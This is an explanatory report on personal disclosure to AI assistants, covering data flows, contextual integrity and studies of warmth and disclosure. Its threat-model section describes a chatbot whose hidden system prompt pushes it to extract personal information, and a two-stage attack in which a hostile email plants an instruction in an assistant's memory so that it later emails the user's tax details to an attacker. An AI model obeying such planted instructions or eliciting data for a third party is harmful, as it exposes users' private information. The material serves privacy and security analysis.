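# Elicited self-disclosure to AI assistants as a security risk

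## What self-disclosure to an assistant is and where it goes

Self-disclosure means sharing personal information about oneself. Psychologists have mostly studied it between people, but people also disclose medical, financial and relationship problems to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are available at any hour. An assistant's manner, questions or assumptions can draw out more than the person meant to say. This is elicited disclosure, even if nobody intended it. It matters for security because what a user types rarely stays in the conversation. Companies store it, software reuses it, and other people can sometimes access or alter it.

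Take an invented message. A self-employed illustrator writes to her assistant late one evening:

> I've missed the deadline on my tax bill and I'm panicking. I made about 61,000 last year. In March I found out I have MS and I've been too tired to do the accounts. Can you write to the tax office and ask for more time? All my income shows up in my bank account, so here's the login and password.

The income figure is clearly relevant. The illness may be a good reason to ask for leniency, though "a serious illness" would probably be enough detail. The password doesn't belong in the letter.

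### The path of the message

The message first enters the **context window**, the text that the model takes as input when it composes a reply. The window also holds the earlier turns of the chat, any documents the assistant has opened, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually can't see. The provider, the company that runs the model and stores the conversations, handles all of this text. If the illustrator is using a bookkeeping app that another firm built on the provider's model, that firm is the operator. It can write its own system prompt, and it can copy her messages if its servers relay them. Someone looking over her shoulder can read the screen. An outside attacker normally can't read the window but may be able to put text there by writing a web page or an email that the assistant later opens. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats such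 text as an instruction. A court has little to seize at this point, since the window is only working input.

The **stored log** of an ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or has security or legal reasons to keep it longer. An operator with its own servers may keep a second log under its own rules. A former partner who still knows the illustrator's ChatGPT password can read or delete that evening's chat. An attacker who breaks into the provider gets the same kind of material from many people at once. A court can order the provider to preserve chats or hand them over, and OpenAI has had to explain to its customers how one court order affected their chats. The illustrator can make the copied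 password useless by changing it, but she has no similar remedy once someone has read her diagnosis.

Some details may be saved to **persistent memory**, either during the chat or later from the log. This is information about a user that the assistant keeps and consults in later conversations. Users can ask the assistant to remember something, and software also curates entries in the background. An entry might read "freelance illustrator, has MS, behind on tax". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so the illustrator's diagnosis could remain after the conversation is deleted. The provider holds this store, as does an operator that has built its own memory, and a court may be able to obtain it as it would other records. Anyone with access to the account can ask the assistant what it remembers, which is much quicker than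 reading months of chats, and can also edit the entries. An outside attacker may also be able to carry out memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content that shapes later conversations.

The word "memory" can refer to a memory feature or to memorisation, and the two are easy to confuse. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory feature, where a user can look up and remove personal details, from memorisation, where a model absorbs strings of text into its parameters during training and leaves no record to find and delete. A chat can end up in both the memory feature and the model's parameters. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

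In **later sessions**, the remembered details return to the context window. Three weeks later, the illustrator asks for help with a pitch to a new client, and the assistant draws on its memory to suggest a line about managing her workload around her MS. If she doesn't notice the line, the client becomes a new recipient of that detail without anyone breaking in. A remembered detail can also leave less visibly, because ChatGPT may use memory when it words a web search. The provider and any operator relaying the session see these uses as they happen, and the new chat adds another log that a court or an intruder could obtain. If an attacker altered the memory earlier, the alteration takes effect in these sessions.

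**Connected tools** such as email let data move both into and out of the assistant. Reading the illustrator's inbox brings in text from strangers, since anyone who knows her address can write to it. Sending mail provides the outward route needed for exfiltration, which means sending data to a party who should not have it. An intruder in her assistant account may also reach her correspondence through the connection, and the operator of a connected service sees whatever the assistant passes to it. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app stops future access but leaves the conversations that already used its data. The provider, and potentially a court, can still access those conversations.

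### Volunteered, elicited and inferred information

*Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026) defines self-disclosure as a voluntary process of sharing information about ourselves. The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) distinguishes volunteered data, which people explicitly share, from observed data, which comes from recording what they do (such as a phone's location), and inferred data, which comes from analysing the other two. An answer to an assistant's question would count as volunteered, but "voluntary" covers a wide range, so that category is worth splitting for assistants.

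The illustrator volunteered her income and diagnosis in her opening message. Suppose the assistant replies that this sounds exhausting and asks whether anyone at home can help. She answers that her husband moved out in January. She chose to say this and wasn't tricked, but the question helped prompt a disclosure that wasn't needed for the tax letter. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives an early statement of this worry. In its example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the assistant replies that it depends on their mood, then asks how they are feeling. This was an anticipated risk at the time, and the paper named two routes to it. Users who take the assistant to be human-like may trust it as they would a person, and the assistant may steer the conversation towards revealing topics.

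Three terms distinguish possible causes of self-disclosure. Warmth is a friendly, empathetic and validating conversational style. Reciprocity is the tendency to respond to another's disclosure or support by disclosing something oneself. Perceived confidentiality is the user's belief that nobody else will read or use what they say. Any of these might have led the illustrator to mention her husband, and a single transcript can't show which ones did. Calling her disclosure elicited means claiming that she would have said less to a curter assistant or a blank form. Testing that claim requires comparing what people disclose to the original assistant with what they disclose to one of those alternatives.

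Inferred information is different again, because the person never states it. Working it out is called attribute inference. A lender reading the illustrator's message might conclude that she has no accountant, no sick pay and a worse year ahead, and might care more about those guesses than about the figure she gave. Some requests fall between stating a fact and leaving it to inference. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blind user who asks for a description "the way you'd tell a blind person". This formatting request also discloses a disability.

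Users who leave out their names may still be identifiable from other details they share. *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct identifiers from indirect ones, which can identify a person only in combination, such as a university and a graduation year. In a small town, an occupation, an illness and the month of its diagnosis might be enough.

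Ive and colleagues counted an answer as oversharing if it gave details beyond what the chatbot had explicitly asked for. That test suits a fixed questionnaire but works badly for elicited disclosure, because it misses excessive disclosures when the assistant asks for too much. This report instead defines oversharing as disclosing more than the task needs, or something whose exposure would harm the user or another person. Information can meet the second condition without meeting the first. For example, the illustrator's income is necessary for her tax affairs, but its exposure could still harm her.

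### Contextual integrity

If the income figure is both necessary and sensitive, knowing that it is sensitive isn't enough to decide where it may go. Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed instead that information should flow only as the norms of its original setting allow. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that some of these norms govern what is appropriate to reveal in a setting, while norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards.

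The fuller version in Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which it moves, such as consent, confidence or legal compulsion

When the illustrator reports her earnings to the tax office, she is both sender and subject, the office is the recipient, the information is financial, and the law requires her to send it. That flow fits its setting, so Nissenbaum would say the illustrator has given up no privacy. In Nissenbaum's account, privacy means that information flows appropriately, which doesn't require secrecy.

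The line about MS in the client pitch fails the test. The subject and the type of information are the same as in her original message, but the recipient is now a client, and a condition she mentioned to excuse a late payment now appears in a sales letter. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI companies that refer chats to the authorities, states that changing even one parameter creates a different flow that needs a new justification. Her earlier agreement to switch memory on is not enough to justify this one.

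Assistants don't fit the scheme neatly in a few places. Taheri and colleagues argue that people judge the same disclosure against two recipients at once, a non-judging conversational partner and a company that holds data, and that the two call for opposite norms. Memory also changes the transmission principle, in their terms, from ephemeral and scoped to persistent and global, so a remark made for one task becomes available to all of them.

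*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) raises two broader objections: that contextual integrity cannot account for violations that arise when software infers new facts, and that a theory built on norms cannot condemn a harmful practice once everyone is used to it. The second objection seems too strong. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but then asks whose interests a flow of information serves, which ethical and political values it affects and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. If patients expect their records to reach employers, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, and medicine will work less well even if the practice has become normal.

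The disagreement over inference is harder to resolve. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what someone derives from it, and thinks the theory can answer. She concedes more about raw signals such as mouse clicks, which have no meaning for a norm to attach to, but that concession matters less here because chat text does have meaning. The theory still leaves a gap when the assistant uses the diagnosis to shape its advice without sending it to anyone new, since none of the five parameters need change. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter, for use, and that she finds the case for it increasingly persuasive. Assistants with memory seem to be a good argument for adding it.

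### Why security comes into it

Privacy analysis is about whether a flow of information is appropriate, while security analysis is about what an adversary could make happen. Conversation changes the possibilities for an adversary in ways that an ordinary customer database does not.

The user supplies the data. A bank's form has a box for income but none for a diagnosis, so its designer has already limited what a thief could take. A chat box has no such limit, and a user can type anything into it, including a bank password. If the chat is less well guarded than the bank, a thief could get the password there without breaching the bank's defences.

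The amount of data also depends on how the assistant behaves. If a warmer reply or an extra question leads people to say more, a product team can affect how much data could be stolen by changing the assistant's tone and phrasing, without changing any security code. Someone who wants the data can use the same methods. Social engineering means getting information, money or access by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a system, and an assistant can do it in thousands of conversations at once.

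Storage also affects the assistant's later behaviour, because the persistent memory that holds the diagnosis also supplies text that steers the next reply. Anyone who can write to that memory may be able to influence what the assistant says to the illustrator or does with her email. Persistent memory therefore links theft and corruption of a record, which engineers usually treat as separate problems.

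### Three threat models

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, what they can access and whom the defender trusts. We need three threat models for self-disclosure to assistants, because a different party is untrustworthy in each.

An ordinary assistant can collect too much without anyone being malicious. The provider wants a helpful product, the assistant asks friendly questions and keeps the answers, and the harm comes later from a breach, a snooping relative or a reuse that nobody anticipated. KC and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a cancer survivor whose national law allows them not to disclose the past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the same chatbot later helps them fill in an insurance questionnaire. Its draft doesn't mention cancer but does refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career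 break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Each step in the scenario is lawful by itself, and a reviewer who checked any one of them would rightly find nothing wrong. KC and colleagues call the result compositional harm. Collecting less, keeping less and stopping details from crossing between tasks would reduce this risk.

**An assistant built to extract personal information.** *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack carried out through the conversation itself, in which an adversary writes a system prompt that makes a chatbot seek personal information while it chats. The adversary needs little technical skill and no access to the inside of the model. Several platforms let third parties publish a custom chatbot with just a system prompt, and OpenAI's GPT Store alone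 held more than three million at the time of the paper. The illustrator might pick one that advertises help with late tax returns. She can't see its instructions, and a question about her bank looks much the same whether the answer is needed for her letter or wanted by a thief. She can't rely on the assistant's own privacy warnings, because the adversary decides whether it gives any. The provider of the underlying model may be honest, and is then the party best placed to notice the attack.

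**An honest assistant attacked from outside.** In this case the user, provider and operator are all trustworthy, and the danger comes from material the assistant reads for the user. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that has persistent memory, a tool that reads content from outsiders and a tool that can send data out. The attacker can only plant content where the assistant will read it, and can't change the assistant's code, its system prompt or the user's requests, or open the memory store directly. The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the assistant works, because anyone can set up a similar one and probe it, and because a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a weaker one.

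The attack then runs in two stages, possibly weeks apart. First, a hostile email reaches the illustrator's inbox, the assistant reads it during a routine request, and an instruction from it enters the assistant's memory without her noticing. Nothing happens while she talks about other things. When she asks about her tax return and mentions her income, the stored instruction takes effect and the assistant emails her message to the attacker, who can't tell whether the plan worked until that email arrives. Her request was reasonable, and nobody designed the assistant to harm her. Even if she had left out the password and the diagnosis, the attacker would still have her income.

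## How warmth raises disclosure

Researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in one respect and compare what they reveal, although nobody can check whether the illustrator would still have mentioned her husband to a curter assistant. Warmth might raise disclosure because people repay confidences, feel safe from judgement, grow close to the chatbot, respond to it as though it were human, or decide that the benefits of talking outweigh the risks. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions, and some would apply even if the chatbot weren't warm.

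The results also depend on what the researchers measure. Some studies measure intention by asking people how willing they would be to reveal something. Others ask people afterwards for their impression of how much they disclosed or how intimate it was. A third group counts the questions people answered or the words they wrote. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, observed what 222 people revealed to a chatbot and concluded that different mechanisms drive actual sharing and the intention to share.

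Even a count of actual answers doesn't show whether they were true or whether exposing them would hurt anyone. A measure of emotional disclosure could give a high score to a long, harmless account of a bad week at work, but it would give the illustrator's bank password a very low score.

### Reciprocity

If people reciprocate with machines as they do with each other, they should give fuller answers to a chatbot that talks about itself than to one that only asks questions, and more personal replies when its remarks are more personal. This explanation would be less likely if people ignored the chatbot's remarks about itself, or if any extra sentence before a question raised disclosure as much.

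Youngme Moon tested the idea with computers in *Intimate Exchanges* (2000). *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Before each question, the computer displayed some information about itself. In one case, it said that it could run at up to 266 MHz but rarely reached its full potential because most users never needed such speeds. Then it asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People disclosed more in this version than in one with only the questions. A processor speed isn't a secret, so this wasn't an ordinary exchange of confidences. But the remark about unused potential leads into the question about disappointment, which may have helped as much as any feeling of obligation to reciprocate.

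Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues gave a chatbot more personal material in *"I Hear You, I Feel You"* (2020). Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, summarise the design. The chatbot made small talk about subjects such as favourite holidays and trips to the zoo before it moved on to sensitive questions. In one version it described deep feelings and past experiences during the small talk, and in another it did so less often and less intensely. People disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, according to Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?*

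A chatbot that confides in people may also seem like a better listener. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) separated confiding from listening by using partners' answers prepared in advance. The 492 participants, all university students, spent about 15 minutes answering questions by text and reading a partner's answer to each one. Some of the partners' answers came from other students and some from Google's PaLM 2 model, which the researchers had told to write as fictional students. No partner could react to anything a participant wrote, so attentive listening can't explain the results.

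In the first of two studies, all the participants thought they were talking to a human. On the more personal questions, such as one about a most treasured memory, the model's answers contained more self-disclosing language than the real students' answers. They averaged 38.0 against 32.3 on a measure that adds up the shares of words about oneself, emotions and social life. Participants who read the model's answers also scored higher than those who read the students' answers, though by less (34.8 against 33.3), and they did not write more.

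This supports only a weak form of reciprocity. The difference between participants just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis, and the partner's score accounted for about 3% of the variation in the participant's score. The result is also hard to apply to an ordinary assistant, because the fictional students had life stories to draw on, while an assistant that is honest about being software has little personal to share.

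Themistocleous and colleagues tested whether the information a questioner offers has to be relevant to raise disclosure. They asked 1,276 people in the UK 18 questions on subjects such as drug use, sexual preferences and medical conditions, and counted how many each person chose to answer. Participants who first read why a fictional company wanted each answer responded to 93.3% of the questions on average. The rate was 90.9% for those who read an irrelevant fact about the company, such as the countries it operated in, and 92.0% for those who saw only the question.

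Irrelevant facts clearly didn't help, which counts against the idea that any offering creates an obligation. Giving reasons did better than giving irrelevant facts, but its advantage over saying nothing is doubtful. The paper reports the 1.3-point gap between reasons and no statement as borderline significant (p = 0.050), but gives p = 0.997 for the 1.1-point gap between irrelevant facts and no statement. These p-values are hard to reconcile because the three groups were almost the same size.

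Users can also feel less close to a chatbot that confides too much. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 Korean students completed a scripted session with an AI counsellor. It either stuck to facts, recounted a hurtful experience that someone else had supposedly described to it, or presented the experience and the painful feelings as its own. When the counsellor had a robot's picture, students felt closest to it if it recounted someone else's experience. When it had a photograph of a woman, closeness generally rose with the depth of the disclosure.

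The students chose their replies from prewritten buttons, so the experiment couldn't measure what they themselves would have revealed. The peak for the robot also needs replication, because the researchers removed 21 suspicious responses from the condition in which it appeared.

### Absence of judgement

Fear of a listener's reaction can keep people from disclosing things, especially things they are ashamed of. If this fear is the main obstacle, we would expect people to disclose more to a chatbot than to a person, and the most to a plainly mechanical chatbot. The explanation would look weaker if people felt less judged by a chatbot but didn't disclose more to it.

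Some experiments fit the prediction. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) cites one in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a disembodied voice than to an embodied agent or a human interviewer. In another, people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant, though this measured willingness rather than actual disclosure.

In *Digital Confessions* (2024), a Tilburg University experiment with 286 participants, people feared judgement less when they talked to a chatbot than to a human, but reported disclosures that were no more intimate. They also trusted the human more. These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that people disclose more when they fear judgement less. The only factor that directly affected intimacy was how anonymous people felt, which suggests that lower fear and lower trust didn't simply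 cancel out. Anonymity depends on who can connect the words to the speaker, and a friendly, non-judgemental chatbot can still store every message under the user's account.

The Tilburg researchers also varied how empathetic the human or chatbot was, but their abstract reports no separate result for empathy. Their well-known null finding is about chatbots versus humans, so it isn't evidence that people disclose no more to a warm chatbot than to a cold one.

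In an experiment on human-likeness, the average could also hide opposite reactions that cancel out. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users. One felt less embarrassed and able to share more with ChatGPT because it lacked genuine empathy. Another valued the "human" element and would have been less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake or robotic.

### Growing closeness

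Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's **social penetration theory** (1973) describes relationships as developing through disclosure that grows in breadth (the range of topics) and depth (how personal the details are). *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) illustrates depth with messages from simulated users. A shallow one mentions sketches for a new device, while the deepest describes a tight chest before sending work off and feeling like a fraud.

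The theory predicts that people will tell an assistant more over weeks or months, and that they will reveal more in response to sensitive questions if easier ones come first. If disclosure stayed flat or fell as the conversations continued, that would be evidence against the theory, at least when applied to machines.

The prediction about question order has some support. In the UK experiment, people answered 93.9% of the questions when the least invasive came first, 91.4% in a random order and 89.8% when the most invasive came first. With 18 questions, the difference between the best and worst orders is less than one answer per person. Earlier research found the reverse, with more disclosure when the most intrusive questions came first. People also don't develop a relationship with an online form, so the result may only mean that an alarming first question makes them wary.

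Studies that follow people over time disagree more sharply. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a study by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They disclosed less over time, became less attracted to the chatbot as a social partner, and didn't regard it as a friend by the end. Kwok and colleagues, however, cite research in which disclosure to chatbots became more personal over repeated sessions. People who choose a companion app and keep using it differ from people who talk to a chatbot because a study requires it, and someone who is bored by a chatbot in the first week is unlikely to feel closer to it by the third.

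*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked people with AI companions to also talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for four weeks, and compared how much they reported disclosing to each. The gap on the study's disclosure measure was 0.36 at the first time point, then 0.52, 0.44 and finally 0.18, when it was no longer statistically significant. People may have been opening up to the unfamiliar chatbot by the end, but the gap widened before it narrowed, and the theory would lead us to expect steadier progress.

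A more recent two-wave study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), found that people who used social chatbots more intensively at the start reported more self-disclosure later (β = 0.28). Earlier disclosure also predicted later disclosure, though less strongly (β = 0.14). These results fit the theory, but they don't show that use caused the disclosure. Someone going through a divorce, for example, might talk to a chatbot more and also have more to tell it.

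Disclosure can also change how the assistant behaves. Kwok and colleagues had four language models talk to simulated users whose messages followed planned sequences, so that messages with the same depth of disclosure could follow different conversation histories. The models' replies depended on the history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The effect varied with how much deep disclosure had accumulated, and it usually lasted several turns after the user returned to shallow topics.

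A separate comparison with human supporters found that several of the models' behaviours differed most consistently from the humans' when users stepped back from disclosure. The experiment had no real users, so it can't show whether the altered replies would lead people to disclose more. But when a person confides something and then returns to the tax letter, the assistant may not respond as it did before.

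### Human-like cues

A chatbot's name, face or conversational style may prompt people to treat it like a person, even when they know it isn't one. This idea, which researchers call Computers Are Social Actors, predicts that people will disclose more to a chatbot with a human name than to an otherwise identical one with a product code. The findings on shame count against this prediction, as would any case in which human-like features unsettled people and made them disclose less.

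Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues tested the effect of the name directly. They had 22 adults each talk to two chatbots with the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). People wrote more to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more, although most suspected that both were chatbots. They also rated D12 as slightly friendlier and answered it more emotionally. If emotional expression is the better sign of disclosure, D12 elicited more of it. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how large either difference would be in a wider population.

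The second study by Kleinert and colleagues is a stronger test of the label, with 334 participants, about half of whom also appeared in the first study. Everyone answered the personal questions, and the researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI. Participants who believed this wrote about 182 words on average, about 8% fewer than the 198 written by those who thought the partner was human. But the two groups' scores for self-disclosing language were almost identical, at 34.1. Participants felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI, though closeness still increased during the conversation.

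Other human-like features have mixed effects. Zhang and Zhu found that making a chatbot seem more human could reduce the psychological distance people felt from it, but could also trigger the **uncanny valley**, the discomfort people feel when something artificial is almost but not quite human. Greater trust in the chatbot also didn't necessarily lead to more disclosure. Giving a chatbot a face and a first name might therefore raise the trust users report in surveys without getting them to disclose more.

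### Weighing benefits against privacy costs

The **privacy calculus** is the theory that people decide to disclose something when they expect the gains, such as advice or comfort, to outweigh the losses, such as loss of privacy or dignity. Warmth could raise the expected gains, because an understanding reply makes further help seem likely. It could also lower the expected losses, because a caring manner may make misuse seem less likely. If the theory is right, people with greater privacy concerns should disclose less, and they should be most careful with their most sensitive information.

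Zhang and Zhu found the first pattern but not the second. Privacy concerns reduced actual disclosure, but the effect weakened when the information was highly sensitive, possibly because sensitive information is often what the conversation is about. Someone who wants help with an embarrassing symptom has to mention it, however worried they are about where the information goes. A defender of the privacy calculus could say that the benefit was larger in those cases, but that would make the theory very difficult to refute, since almost any disclosure can be explained afterwards by a large enough benefit.

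People also respond to things that have little to do with what they stand to gain or lose. Themistocleous and colleagues showed some participants invented statistics about how many other people had disclosed the answer to a question. Participants who read that more than 90% had disclosed answered 94.0% of the questions, compared with 89.4% for those who read that fewer than 45% had and 91.8% for those who read nothing about other people. It could be rational to treat other people's behaviour as evidence of risk, but then anyone who can make up a statistic can change how risky disclosure seems. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people revealed more sensitive information to unprofessional-looking websites than to professional-looking ones, roughly the opposite of what they would do if they weighed the risks carefully.

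Interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest that warmth might distort how users weigh the risks of disclosure. A few participants assumed that the developers of an empathetic chatbot would take more care to protect their information. One expected this of Flourish, an app whose stated role was emotional support, but not of ChatGPT. The product's manner and purpose made disclosure seem less risky, but users cannot tell from either who can read the stored conversation.

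### Warm and neutral assistants compared

People notice when a language model is warmer. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), the warmest version was rated 2.83 points higher on warmth than the least warm version, and 1.68 points higher on affective empathy, its apparent sharing of the user's feelings. Pooled results give little support for the idea that people then tell the warmer model more.

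Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 25 experiments on health chatbots, with 4,525 participants in total. The experiments compared chatbots with more and less skilled communication, and empathetic replies were the most common technique. Better communication improved people's evaluations of the chatbot by 0.45 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress, by 0.49. The effect on use of the chatbot, a category that includes how much people disclosed, was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.26.

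An effect of 0.11 would put the average person in the warmer group at about the 54th percentile of the other group. The interval includes no effect, but also a modest one that would put that person at about the 60th percentile. The outcome category combines disclosure with intentions to use the chatbot, and some experiments added jokes, explanations or small talk, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of warmth on disclosure. The reviewers judged only one of the 25 experiments to have a low risk of bias, and none was published after 2023, so few could have involved anything like a current assistant. The effect on use was smaller in later experiments, by about 0.04 for each year. Qin and colleagues suggest that the novelty may have worn off, or that people now expect more.

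Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 chatbot users, and almost all reported disclosing more when they perceived empathy. Some had shared details of grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations, though a few kept to text because they found it too easy to let something slip when speaking aloud. Almost all the users regarded the chatbot's empathy as simulated, but they were encouraged to share because it seemed to understand their situation and responded without judging them. Reminding users that they are talking to software may therefore do little to reduce disclosure if they already know this.

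These accounts help explain how warmth might increase disclosure, but they can't show how often it does. The researchers recruited only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot, and all the participants had used one for therapy or companionship. They also asked participants directly whether perceived empathy had affected what they shared. Someone who told a chatbot about a parent's death may reasonably credit its kindness, but might have told a blunter chatbot too.

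Warmth may have little effect on most people and a large effect on those seeking emotional support, which would reconcile the two bodies of evidence. In the meta-analysis, the effect on use was no larger for mental health chatbots than for those promoting healthy behaviour or giving medical information, but this comparison between topics provides little evidence about differences between people using the same chatbot. The experiments are also poorly suited to finding vulnerable users. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health difficulties or in psychotherapy, and their participants, like those of Jang and colleagues, were students.

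Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes research in which people who were aged 25 to 44, married, religious or on higher incomes were more likely to adopt AI for emotional support and view it positively. The people who seek this support may therefore not fit the usual picture of an isolated user. One researcher noted that Europeans tend to be more cautious about sharing personal information. Effects measured among German or Korean students could easily be too low for some of these groups and too high for others.

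Warmth can also backfire. Some of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed felt manipulated when a chatbot failed and then sympathised with their frustration instead of fixing the problem, and one became less open as a result. Most interviewees wanted little empathy when they were looking up facts or trying to finish a task. The illustrator wanted a letter to the tax office, so a sympathetic reply might have annoyed her. But she was also panicking and had recently been diagnosed with a serious illness, and sympathy might be most welcome in those circumstances.

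The strongest evidence is that warmth makes people like a chatbot more and feel better after talking to it. There is also reasonable evidence that people give slightly more personal answers when their conversation partner does. The evidence that a warm manner makes the average user reveal more in a single conversation is much weaker, and the effect is most likely small. A larger effect is plausible for people who already use chatbots for emotional support, but the evidence comes mainly from their own accounts.

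A small average effect could still matter for security. If one user in fifty responded to a sympathetic question by revealing something a blackmailer could use, the averages in these experiments would barely change, but a provider with a hundred million users would hold two million such disclosures. The experiments mostly counted words, answers or ratings, which can't distinguish that user from one who wrote a little more about something harmless. Researchers could better test the illustrator's case by giving people a practical task, such as drafting a request for more time to pay a bill, and varying only the assistant's manner. They would then count the details the task didn't need, check which were true and assess how much harm each could do if misused.

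## Why users expect confidentiality and who can read their chats

The illustrator may have mentioned her husband because she believed nobody else would read the chat, rather than because the assistant was warm. That belief is partly right, since her friends and clients can't normally see her chats. But the provider's staff may read some of them, and a court can demand copies.

### Why a chat feels private

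A chat window shows very little besides the user's messages and the assistant's replies. No other person appears in it, and nothing on the screen shows the messages reaching a company's servers.

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. They borrowed a distinction between horizontal privacy (from other people) and vertical privacy (from institutions). On social media, the friend who reads a post is separate from the platform that stores it. On a companion app, the company runs the character that the user confides in, so users can behave as they would with a discreet friend while the company records the conversation.

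The interviewees felt safe from judgement and liked that the companion had no connection to their real social circle. They weren't naive about the company, and many chose carefully what to share. One described telling the companion only "medium range" secrets. But many felt unsure or powerless about what the company did with their data. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) found the same split among Reddit users, who talked to ChatGPT to keep their mental health problems from other people, then worried about the company's access.

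Some users even assume that the law protects their chats as it would protect what they tell a doctor or therapist. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Seven assumed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covered their chats, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies stored them. HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to the public. Participants also tended to treat the chatbot's empathy as a sign of accountability. This mistake is understandable, because human therapists offer empathy and are also held accountable through licensing.

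People can come to treat a chatbot as a therapist without deciding to. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans over six months, with diaries and repeat interviews for some of them. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into discussing personal problems, often without noticing. Someone who signed up for help with invoices may never have considered whether the service was a suitable place to discuss a separation.

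Kwesi and colleagues also describe an "intangible vulnerability", in which people undervalue emotional disclosures compared with financial details or their location. Surveys give this some support. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues asked 211 regular users in the UK what they would share if it were relevant to their task. Of these, 93.4% were not at all willing to share banking details, but only 20.9% said the same of their health and medical history.

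American respondents seemed much warier of sharing health information. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users, of whom 70.0% were reluctant to share medical information and 94.8% were reluctant to share credit card numbers. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference between the surveys. American respondents were asked which kinds of information they were hesitant to share, but were not told to assume a task that required it. The British question included such a task, which is closer to the situation of a person with a worrying symptom.

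Most of the Americans (80.9%) were also reluctant to share computer information such as passwords. The illustrator might well have said the same when calm, but she was panicking about a deadline when she typed her password.

### What users know and what they do about it

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered it more sensitive than email but less sensitive than a phone call, which is odd because providers normally keep full transcripts of chats, while phone companies don't normally keep transcripts of calls. An offer of $200 in value wasn't enough to persuade them to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their data.

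Many users don't know what happens to their chats. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and found that about 60% didn't know whether their chats were used to train models. A poll by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy-focused products, gave a similar figure of 53%. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reported that 75% of the poll's respondents didn't realise, or weren't sure, that law enforcement could subpoena chats. One in three had told a chatbot secrets they had kept from people they trusted.

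Asking users directly about who can read their chats can make them look better informed than they are. When Malki and colleagues described the authorities using someone's chat history as evidence, 93.4% of participants thought it was possible, but only 46.4% had heard of it before. For company staff reading chats, the figures were 91.0% and 39.8%. Most people can work out that others might read a stored conversation, but they may not think of it while typing.

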